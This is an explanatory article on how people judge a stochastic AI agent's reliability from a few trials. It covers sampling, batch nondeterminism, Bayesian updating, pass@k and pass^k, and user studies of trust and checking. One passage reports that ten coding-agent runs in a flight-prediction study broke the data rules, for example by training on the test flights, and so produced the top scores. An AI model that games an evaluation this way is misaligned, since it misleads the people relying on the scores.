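# How people judge the reliability of a stochastic AI system from a few trials

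## What a stochastic AI system is and what it means to call it reliable

A stochastic AI system can give different outputs to the same input, so it may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known example. Agents are another example. They are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a database. A trial, or run, is one attempt by the system at one task. Run-to-run variation is the difference in outcome between runs of the same system on the same task. The success probability for a task is the share of runs that would succeed if the system repeated the task indefinitely.

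A person who has tried an agent four times must estimate from those four outcomes how often it would succeed, because a success probability can't be observed directly. People get little practice at this from ordinary software, since a spreadsheet formula that worked yesterday will almost always work today.

### From one prompt to many outputs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token, usually using a pseudo-random number. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

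Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, work through a toy case. A customer-support agent is about to respond to a refund request, and only four next tokens are possible. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the decoder strays from the top-scoring token. The scores stay the same in every row below; only the temperature changes.

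| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and denies the request outright in about 2, even though the customer's message is the same each time. A deterministic algorithm makes the draw, so an engineer can replay a run exactly by fixing the algorithm's starting value, the model, the input and the hardware conditions, but ordinary users don't have that control.

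In a chat, a different token may change only the phrasing. In an agent, software executes the model's text as an instruction and feeds the result back to the model. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects "active" records in one run and "active or pending" records in another. The two queries return different rows, and every later step of each run builds on those rows.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this process in 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. Two runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one open model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was the fifth token. In one example, two runs had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework, and their text was identical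 for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run began to write about searching for a particular piece of code, and the other about checking the Django source. The first run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. One pair of runs cannot prove that the wording caused the failure, but it is easy to trace how the phrase led to the search and the search to the faulty change.

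### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Both Django runs used temperature zero. At that setting the decoder normally takes the top-scoring token rather than drawing one at random, so in theory the two runs should have been identical.

The same request can get different outputs partly because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a standard computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction before adding 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, says the main cause of varying outputs is the way servers group requests. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. The chip's routines add numbers in a different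 order for different batch sizes, so the same request can get slightly different scores when traffic changes. A more popular account attributes the changes in order to graphics chips working in parallel, with parts that finish in an unpredictable order.

The company tested this by sending one prompt, about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers swapped in routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout, which directly confirmed the cause. The new routines are slower. In a separate timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of them.

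Such small disturbances matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices a small model made when processing texts one at a time with its choices when processing them in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of them, or 0.19%. All the changes occurred in the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Rerunning the texts one at a time changed nothing. Because answers contain many tokens, even a low rate of change per token can affect many answers. On school mathematics problems, batching changed at least one token in 53.8% of the answers, before the researchers retrained the model to make near-ties rarer.

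Even with perfect arithmetic, the agent's surroundings can change. Web pages and databases get new contents, tools time out, and a provider may replace the model without notice. Hydari and Iqbal point out that rerunning an agent that uses live data is a different experiment unless someone has frozen that data.

A low temperature isn't always desirable either. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero, with the same supporting software. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. Outcomes still differed between runs at zero.

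Many of the strongest current models no longer let users change the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit it too. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers an earlier Anthropic model, says the temperature must be set to 1.0 or left unset. People who use these models have to accept that outputs vary and ask how much.

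### Three questions about one agent

Suppose a company has an agent that files expense reports. It reads the receipts, fills in the form, assigns each cost to a budget and submits it. Maria, who runs the finance office, gives it the receipts from a colleague's trip to Lisbon, and the report comes back correct. She wants to know whether the agent is reliable, which could mean any of three things.

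She could be asking whether it would file the Lisbon report correctly again. The answer is a single success probability, and she can get direct evidence by giving it the same receipts ten more times.

She could be asking whether the agent will file other people's expense reports correctly, which depends on what those reports contain. Suppose 80% of the company's reports involve only card receipts, and the agent gets these reports right in 95% of runs. The other 20% include handwritten receipts in foreign currencies, and the agent gets those reports right in 40% of runs. Its success rate across all reports is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. If the Lisbon trip was all card payments, rerunning it a hundred times would suggest a success rate of about 95% and wouldn't show how well the agent handles handwritten receipts.

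Or she could be asking whether the agent can do something else, such as disputing a hotel charge or forecasting next year's travel budget. Expense reports don't test that directly, no matter how many there are, so she has to reason by analogy. People often do this by assuming that what is hard or easy for a person is also hard or easy for AI, which researchers call human projection.

An overall success rate can hide whether an agent's results vary between runs of the same task or only between different tasks of the same kind. Suppose two agents both score 84% on writing reports. The first has an 84% chance of getting any report right on each run. The second gets 84 of every 100 reports right every time and the other 16 wrong every time. If the first agent fails, running it again will probably work. Rerunning the second won't help, but the user can learn which reports to do by hand. A central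 criticism of current testing in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is that average success rates do not separate agents that fail on predictable tasks from agents that fail at random.

Their alternative borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They measure consistency (whether repeated runs agree), robustness (whether performance holds up under changed conditions), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do). To score the consistency of outcomes, they calculate $(2p-1)^2$ for each task, where $p$ is the probability of success, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Maria's agent with an 84% chance on every report would score (2 ×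 0.84 − 1)², or about 0.46. The agent that always fails on the same 16 reports would score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from capability, so an agent that failed every task every time would get full marks for consistent outcomes, which is far from what people ordinarily mean by "reliable". For someone deciding whether to hand over work, a reliable system must also succeed dependably, both over repeated runs of a task and across the range of tasks it receives. The separate measures are still useful, because the researchers used them on 15 models and two sets of test tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their robustness tests also cover cases between rerunning a task and trying a new one, such as whether an agent still copes when "cancel my subscription" is reworded as "end my plan".

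### Trust, reliance and calibration

People use the word "trust" even more loosely. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note that a person who claims to trust an AI tool may mean that it performs well, that they would depend on it when unsure, that it is in some sense sincere or good, or just that they use it. Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, because trust requires something like good will from the trusted party. Everett and colleagues reply that people do treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not the philosophers are right about the concept.

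For judging success rates, we can define trust narrowly as the belief that the system will succeed, and reliance as acting on its output. This definition of trust leaves out moral trust, which also matters because an accurate agent might still leak salary data, but it lets us compare a person's trust with the system's success rate.

How often people use an agent is weak evidence of how good they think it is, because people often act in ways that don't match their beliefs. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Maria might submit an unchecked report minutes before a deadline while half expecting a mistake, or, because the auditors require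 it, check every line of a report she is sure is right.

Calibration of trust is how closely a user's estimate of the success probability matches the real one. Overtrust is an estimate that is too high, and undertrust one that is too low. (Rabanser and colleagues use "calibration" for the agent's own stated confidence, which is a separate matter, though they warn that bad calibration there can lead users to overtrust.) Both errors can occur in the same person at once. Suppose Maria has the overall figure exactly right and expects 84% success on every report. Over 100 reports, her expectations compare with the real averages like this:

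| Type of report | Reports | Maria's estimate | Real success probability | Failures she expects | Real failures, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card receipts only | 80 | 84% | 95% | 12.8 | 4 |
| Handwritten foreign receipts | 20 | 84% | 40% | 3.2 | 12 |
| All reports | 100 | 84% | 84% | 16 | 16 |

Maria undertrusts the agent by 11 percentage points on card receipts and overtrusts it by 44 on handwritten ones, so whether she trusts it too much depends on the task. She can't detect either error from the total number of failures, because she expects 16 and on average gets 16. If she spreads her checks evenly across the reports, four in five go to card receipts, where only one report in 20 is wrong.

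Failures also become harder to notice as agents improve. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can carry out multi-step work across code, browsers and professional software, and it tends to test its code thoroughly before finishing, which should remove many obvious errors. If an agent fails in half its runs, someone who watches ten runs will almost certainly see a failure, but if it fails in one run out of 50, there is about an 82% chance that all ten succeed.

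## How much a few trials can show

A much worse agent, one that fails an average of one run in five, will also succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Probability theory gives exact rules for how far such results should move an estimate, and those rules are the standard for judging how people revise theirs.

### Updating an estimate

Suppose Maria gives the expense agent the Lisbon receipts five times, starting afresh each time, and all five reports are correct. Her prior is how plausible she found each possible success probability $p$ on this task before the first run. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these plausibilities by the chance that an agent with that $p$ would produce five correct reports, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new plausibilities are her posterior.

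For outcomes that are either successes or failures, statisticians usually describe the prior with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The chance of seeing $s$ successes and $f$ failures is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$. Multiplying the two gives $p^{a+s-1}(1-p)^{b+f-1}$, which is another Beta distribution, so updating amounts to adding the new successes to $a$ and the new failures to $b$. The mean of a Beta distribution is $a/(a+b)$. With $S = a+b$ and $n$ trials, this gives

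$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{S \times \text{prior mean} + s}{S + n}$$

$S$ is the weight of the prior, measured in imagined trials. A prior with a mean of 80% and a weight of 10 works as if Maria had already seen eight successes and two failures.

If she treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the runs, her prior has a mean of 50% and a weight of 2. Five successes in five runs then give a posterior mean of (1 + 5)/(2 + 5) = 6/7, or about 86%. Under this posterior, the chance that the true value lies below $x$ is $x^6$, which reaches 5% at $x \approx 0.61$. She can therefore be 95% sure that the agent succeeds more than 61% of the time, but that bound is too low to reassure a finance office much. The chance that the next five runs also all succeed is 6/11, or about 55%.

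Other priors give other answers to the same five successes:

| Prior | Before any run | After five successes | After a sixth run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea (mean 50%, weight 2) | 50% | 86% | 75% |
| Good record on similar work (mean 80%, weight 10) | 80% | 87% | 81% |
| Firm doubts (mean 50%, weight 20) | 50% | 60% | 58% |

After five successes, the person with no idea and the person who knew of a good record hold almost the same estimate. One failure should then lower the first person's estimate by 11 percentage points and the second's by 5. To show that somebody overreacted to a failure, an experimenter therefore has to know both the person's estimate before the failure and how much weight their prior carried.

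### How long a streak has to be

One can also judge the streak without a prior, by comparing how often agents of different quality would produce it. An agent with a 90% success rate succeeds in all five trials 59% of the time, compared with 17% for a 70% agent and 3% for a 50% agent. Five straight successes are therefore good evidence against a 50% agent, but only weak evidence for a 90% agent over a 70% one. If Maria had thought the 90% and 70% agents equally likely before the trials, she should now be 78% confident that she has the better one.

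To support the claim "at least 95%" with 95% confidence, the streak must be long enough that an agent below that level would produce it no more than 5% of the time. That requires $0.95^n \le 0.05$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

so Maria needs 59 successes in a row. For "at least 99%" she needs 299. (A rough rule is to divide 3 by the failure rate one is willing to tolerate.) A single failure along the way raises the 59 runs to 93.

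The usual formula for the error in an observed success rate $\hat p$, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is misleading when every run succeeds. It gives an error of zero whether there were five runs or 500. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this does not establish a success probability of one.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout. If the provider replaces the model after run 40, Maria has 40 successes from one system and 19 from another.

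### Reruns of one task and single runs of many

Even from 59 correct Lisbon reports, Maria would learn only how reliable the agent is on that report. Suppose she wants its success rate over all the company's reports, which was 84% in the earlier example. She could estimate that rate by running ten different reports once each, whereas ten runs of one report would only let her estimate the agent's success rate on that report.

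Milletarì and Kundu work out the uncertainty when someone draws $M$ tasks at random and runs each of them $N$ times:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{w}{MN}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success probabilities from task to task, and $w$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance between runs of the same task. More reruns shrink only the second term. For Maria's reports, $\tau^2$ is about 0.048 and $w$ about 0.086, which gives the following typical errors in her estimate of the overall rate:

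| What she runs | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One random report, ten times | 10 | 24 points |
| Ten random reports, once each | 10 | 12 points |
| Ten random reports, ten times each | 100 | 7.5 points |
| 100 random reports, once each | 100 | 3.7 points |

However many times she reran those ten reports, the error would never fall below 7 points, because she would still have seen only ten reports. But if she cares only about the Lisbon trip, ten reruns of it are better than a single run of anything.

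A common mistake is to count every rerun as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty, and the average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

New tasks that closely resemble old ones can also add little information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this with mathematics problems that come in families, each made from one template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the average score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.65 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24. In the same test on SWE-bench Verified, drawing 40 coding tasks from eight sources carried almost no such penalty. So if Maria spends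 an hour on ten near-copies of a card-receipt report, she may learn little more than she would from one, but she has to find out whether two tasks are near-copies for the agent.

### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers who run an agent several times on each task usually report the results as pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ do, again averaged over tasks. For a single task with success probability $p$ and independent runs,

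$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

If an agent solves a task half the time, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 3% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 is the more useful measure for someone who can retry and recognise a good result, while pass^5 is more useful for someone who needs a recurring job done correctly every time.

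Nobody knows $p$, so researchers estimate both figures from $c$ successes in $m$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Given $m$ runs, the estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. With seven successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is about 8%.

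Milletarì and Kundu show that simply raising the observed success rate to the power $k$, which here would give 17%, overestimates the chance of $k$ successes in a row on average. This is because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 51% chance of three successes in a row, but cubing the rate seen in five runs gives 58% on average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a checking procedure that runs each task five times, uses this shortcut.

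Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on every problem. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview running in supporting software called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of problems on a single run. Given five runs, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% all five times. So for about 37% of the problems, five runs would give a mixture of successes and failures.

That is a lot of run-to-run variation, but much less than there would be if all the problems were equally hard for the agent. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

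The balance is different for other agents and tasks. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business planning problems, such as routing deliveries and scheduling staff, and ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, three times on each problem. The last two columns below show what pass@k and pass^k would be if every task in the row were equally hard.

| Agent and tasks | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k | pass@k if equally hard | pass^k if equally hard |
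|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, software problems | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 88% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, software problems | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, easy planning | 3 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% | 78% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, hard planning | 3 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% | 36% | 0.3% |

On the hard planning problems, the chance of at least one success is nearly what it would be if all the problems were equally difficult. The agent succeeded in 14 of 102 runs. These successes were spread across 11 problems, nine of which it solved only once. After one success on a problem, another run on the same problem succeeded only about 29% of the time. These numbers are rough because there were only 34 problems, with three runs each.

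DeepSWE-preview's successes are far better evidence. A Beta distribution with a mean of 34.4% and a weight of 0.8 imagined trials roughly reproduces its record, giving a pass@5 of 56% and a pass^5 of 15%. With this distribution as the prior for a fresh problem of the same kind, one success raises the estimate from 34% to 71%, and one failure lowers it to 15%. When tasks differ greatly in difficulty, a user can therefore learn a good deal from one trial about the task they tried, though much less about the next one, so the usual warning that one trial proves nothing is too strong.

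Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would show a similar mixture. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran them repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of desktop and web tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single runs and solved 61.2% of the tasks three times out of three. Both models are well behind the current best, so these success rates are out of date, but each model clearly solved some tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

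Part of that gap came from the instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what would count as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Small cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%. A success probability therefore applies to a particular request in particular surroundings, so five trials of a vague request don't measure how reliably the system would handle a clearer one.

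An agent's average score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the same test of a mid-range coding agent five times. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Someone who ran the test once would have had a good estimate of the average but could not have told which scenarios the agent passed only some of the time.

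### Telling two agents apart

People often try a new agent to see whether it beats the old one, which usually takes more evidence than finding out whether it works at all. When Bjarnason and colleagues scored each of their 12 setups ten times on the same 500 problems, each setup's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B scored 21.4% on one pass and 26.4% on another, with nothing changed. Most published scores come from a single pass, so an announced improvement of two or three points may be due to chance alone.

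They calculate how many passes each agent needs with a standard formula:

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

$\Delta$ is the difference to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score between passes. The two $z$ values add up to 2.8 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. With their median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes nine passes per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Each pass covers 500 problems, so the one-point comparison takes 18,000 attempts per agent.

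Those passes would establish a difference on these 500 problems, but not necessarily on others. Wang (2025) illustrates this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, each always giving the same answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Reruns would always repeat that result, but a fresh set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, because the random choice of questions alone moves a score by about five points.

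Wang also shows that reruns are still useful for comparing models. If both models answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, so much of the variation from the choice of questions cancels out. Most of what remains is variation between answers to the same question, which averaging over reruns reduces. On a set of 164 programming problems, an analysis that ignores the shared questions and uses one answer to each can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers lowers that threshold to between two and four points. So Maria should run the agent on many different reports if she wants its overall rate, but if she is choosing between two agents, she should run both on the same reports, more than once per report.

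A handful of runs won't reliably show which of two similar agents is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each result by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six combinations of agent and model each did this one task 52 times. The six average scores were within 0.95 percentage points of each other, while the typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 1.07 points across runs. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. They estimate that telling the agents apart would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

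Podivilov and colleagues put more trust in small samples, saying that after four or five real sessions a developer can usually tell which of two coding assistants is nicer to work with. They offer this as common experience and did not test it, but it need not conflict with the other results, because a developer in a session sees how the agent plans, explains itself and recovers from mistakes, which is far more information than one pass or fail. Large differences also show up in few trials. In the 312 runs of the flight study, every result that kept to the rules beat the program the agents started from, so one run was enough to tell whether an agent helped at all.

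### Successes picked out of several tries

All the calculations so far count every run, but people often don't. Someone whose agent fails will try again, keep the version that works and show it to a colleague. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, so the colleague will probably see a correct report.

Suppose the colleague begins with no idea how good the agent is. If they take the report for a single trial, their estimate of its success rate should rise from 50% to 67%. If they know it was the best of five tries, their estimate should rise only to 57%, and for the best of 20, only to 52%. A success picked out of 20 tries is almost no evidence, because nearly any agent could succeed at least once in that many.

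Stopping at the first success does no harm if the user counts the earlier failures and applies Bayes' rule, which gives the same posterior for three failures and a success whether the user planned four runs or stopped because the fourth one worked. The raw success rate, however, is too high on average. If many people each run an agent that succeeds 30% of the time until it first succeeds, their individual success rates will average about 52%. Three in ten of them stop after one run with a 100% success rate, and the rates of those who need many runs can't fall far enough below 30% to offset this.

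A user who tries several agents and keeps the one with the best record also tends to overestimate its reliability. If six agents each succeed 70% of the time and each gets five trials, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them succeeds in all five. That agent will look like the best of the six, though it is no better than the others. A few new trials of the chosen agent, counted separately from the trials used to choose it, remove the bias.

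Retrying can still be a good way to get work done. In the flight study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka worked out what a team would gain by running an agent several times, discarding any result that broke the rules and keeping the one that scored best on a set of test flights the agents could also use. They then scored the chosen program on a million flights the agents had never seen. The median result rose from 74.1% with one attempt to 74.9% with three and 75.5% with ten. Retrying mostly reduced the risk of a poor result. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 2.4 points and the 95th by only 0.8. On flights from the following year, the benefit of three attempts over one shrank from 0.8 points to 0.2, so a good part of it was specific to the year the agents had worked with.

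It was essential to exclude the runs that broke the rules first, because a team that simply kept the top score would have picked one of them. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training the program on the test flights, and those ten included the seven highest scores in the study. The best of them reached 82.9%, against 77.0% for the best run that followed the rules.

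## Choosing the trials and telling whether each one succeeded

The calculations so far took for granted that Maria knows which runs succeeded. Suppose she only skims each report and catches half of the wrong ones. An agent that gets 60% of reports right will then seem to get 80% right, because half of its failures pass as successes. If $m$ is the share of failures that a user misses, then

$$\text{apparent success rate} = p + (1-p)\,m$$

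A streak of successes is also weaker evidence when some failures go unnoticed. Five correct reports in a row are about 19 times as likely from an agent with a 90% success rate as from one with a 50% rate. If Maria misses half of the failures, five reports that look correct are only 3.3 times as likely from the better agent. If she misses nine in ten, they are only 1.2 times as likely, so the streak barely helps her tell the two agents apart.

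Easy tasks cause the same problem. If both agents almost always get card receipts right, the user can't tell them apart by reading card-receipt reports, however many there are. A trial is informative only if good and bad agents tend to perform differently on it and the user can see the difference.

### What people try

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants could ask it anything and flag any answer they objected to. They held 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on topics from their everyday use. They often failed to find the problems they expected, and people who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

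People's trust rose after they looked for problems, whether or not they found any. Trusting a system more after finding no problems is reasonable if the search could have found them. But according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the study, users often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, and could overlook subtle social bias. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still describe male and female job applicants differently.

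Trust also rose among people who did find a problem, which is more surprising. This could be reasonable, since someone who expected half the answers to be bad and found one bad answer in ten should trust the chatbot more. Tolsdorf and colleagues suspect a less sensible cause: users take the answers to be deliberate and reasoned, and judge the chatbot by how useful it seems. Comparing trust before and after the probing can't show that the probing raised it, because two helpful conversations about anything might also have raised it.

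People who want a chatbot to do a job well also test it loosely. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes interviews with 20 users of the AI assistant Copilot. Nearly all had their own rules for writing prompts, and these often conflicted. Some described everything in detail, while others kept prompts short. Most had learned their rules by trial and error, and nobody mentioned using the vendor's guidance.

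Run-to-run variation could produce such contradictions. Suppose a system succeeds half the time however the prompt is worded. Someone who fails once and then tries a longer prompt has a 50% chance of success, and may credit the extra detail. Someone who tries a shorter prompt instead is just as likely to succeed, and may credit the brevity. Running the original prompt again as well would make either mistake less likely.

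Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, cited in *PatchLens* (2026), found that non-experts tended to generalise from single outputs instead of varying their prompts in a controlled way. *PromptAid* (2023) warns that people overgeneralise from single failures in particular, and argues for comparing prompts on a small, representative set of cases. In a laboratory study of *ChainForge* (2023), a tool for comparing prompts and models, a few participants struggled to imagine a systematic test even though they knew AI or had programmed with language models.

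Users of PatchLens, a tool that teaches non-experts how language models work internally, did vary their prompts. They took question forms from the tutorial and filled them with their own content. Users of a similar tool, Transformer Explainer, mostly just added words to its default sentence. The PatchLens researchers suggest that people may be willing to try variations but lack a template to start from. If so, a list of things to change in an expense report, such as the currency, the handwriting or a missing date, might help Maria more than advice to test carefully.

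### When people check and when they stop

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources. These habits are self-reported, and the real ones may be worse.

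About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This saves time but makes the system seem more reliable than it is, because a wrong answer that looks right counts as a success. Kelley and colleagues raise the same worry about errors that are hard to detect.

Others had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the AI. That can be a sensible way to save effort, but their estimate of its reliability then has little chance to fall, because they are no longer looking for failures.

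Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, builds this into a model of how people work with AI. In the model, people are less likely to check an assistant's work the more reliable it seems and the more effort checking takes, unless the task can't be completed without checking. For example, Maria can tell a colleague that a report is correct without opening a receipt, but she has to look at the receipts to say which one supports the hotel charge. So far Trattner has only simulated the model, although earlier research on automation supports the link between perceived reliability and checking.

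### Learning an adviser's record, with and without the answers

A user who wants to check an answer may still have no way to do it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test how much this matters. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

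The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. Over the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of participants who ended up with the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

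| Experiment | Adviser | Correct answers shown? | Participant's view of the last question | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | Sure, and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | Sure, and correct | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | Sure, and correct | 25% | – | 6% |
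| 3 | One-line hint | No | Sure, and correct | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | Sure, correct or not | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | Sure, correct or not | 51% | 45% | – |

People followed the adviser with the good record far more often when they got feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the adviser with the good record less often (38% against 48%), but those two groups had only 97 people in total, so chance could easily explain the gap. Experiment 3 is better evidence for the effect of feedback than the comparison between Experiments 1 and 2, because it assigned people to feedback at random, while the researchers ran Experiments 1 and 2 at different times.

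The 67% in Experiment 3 were wrong to give way on that question, since the adviser was arguing against a correct answer, but they had good reason to listen. Across the study, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, while this adviser had been right four times out of four. If someone started with no idea how good the adviser was, the rule above for coin-like trials gives it a 5/6 chance of being right the next time.

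By the same rule, an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four has a 1/6 chance of being right next time. With two options, it makes sense to lean towards the other answer. Yet in Experiment 1, 61% of people who had just watched the adviser fail four times took its advice on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so feedback only partly corrected people's reliance. Participants in that group rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed advice from a source they said they distrusted.

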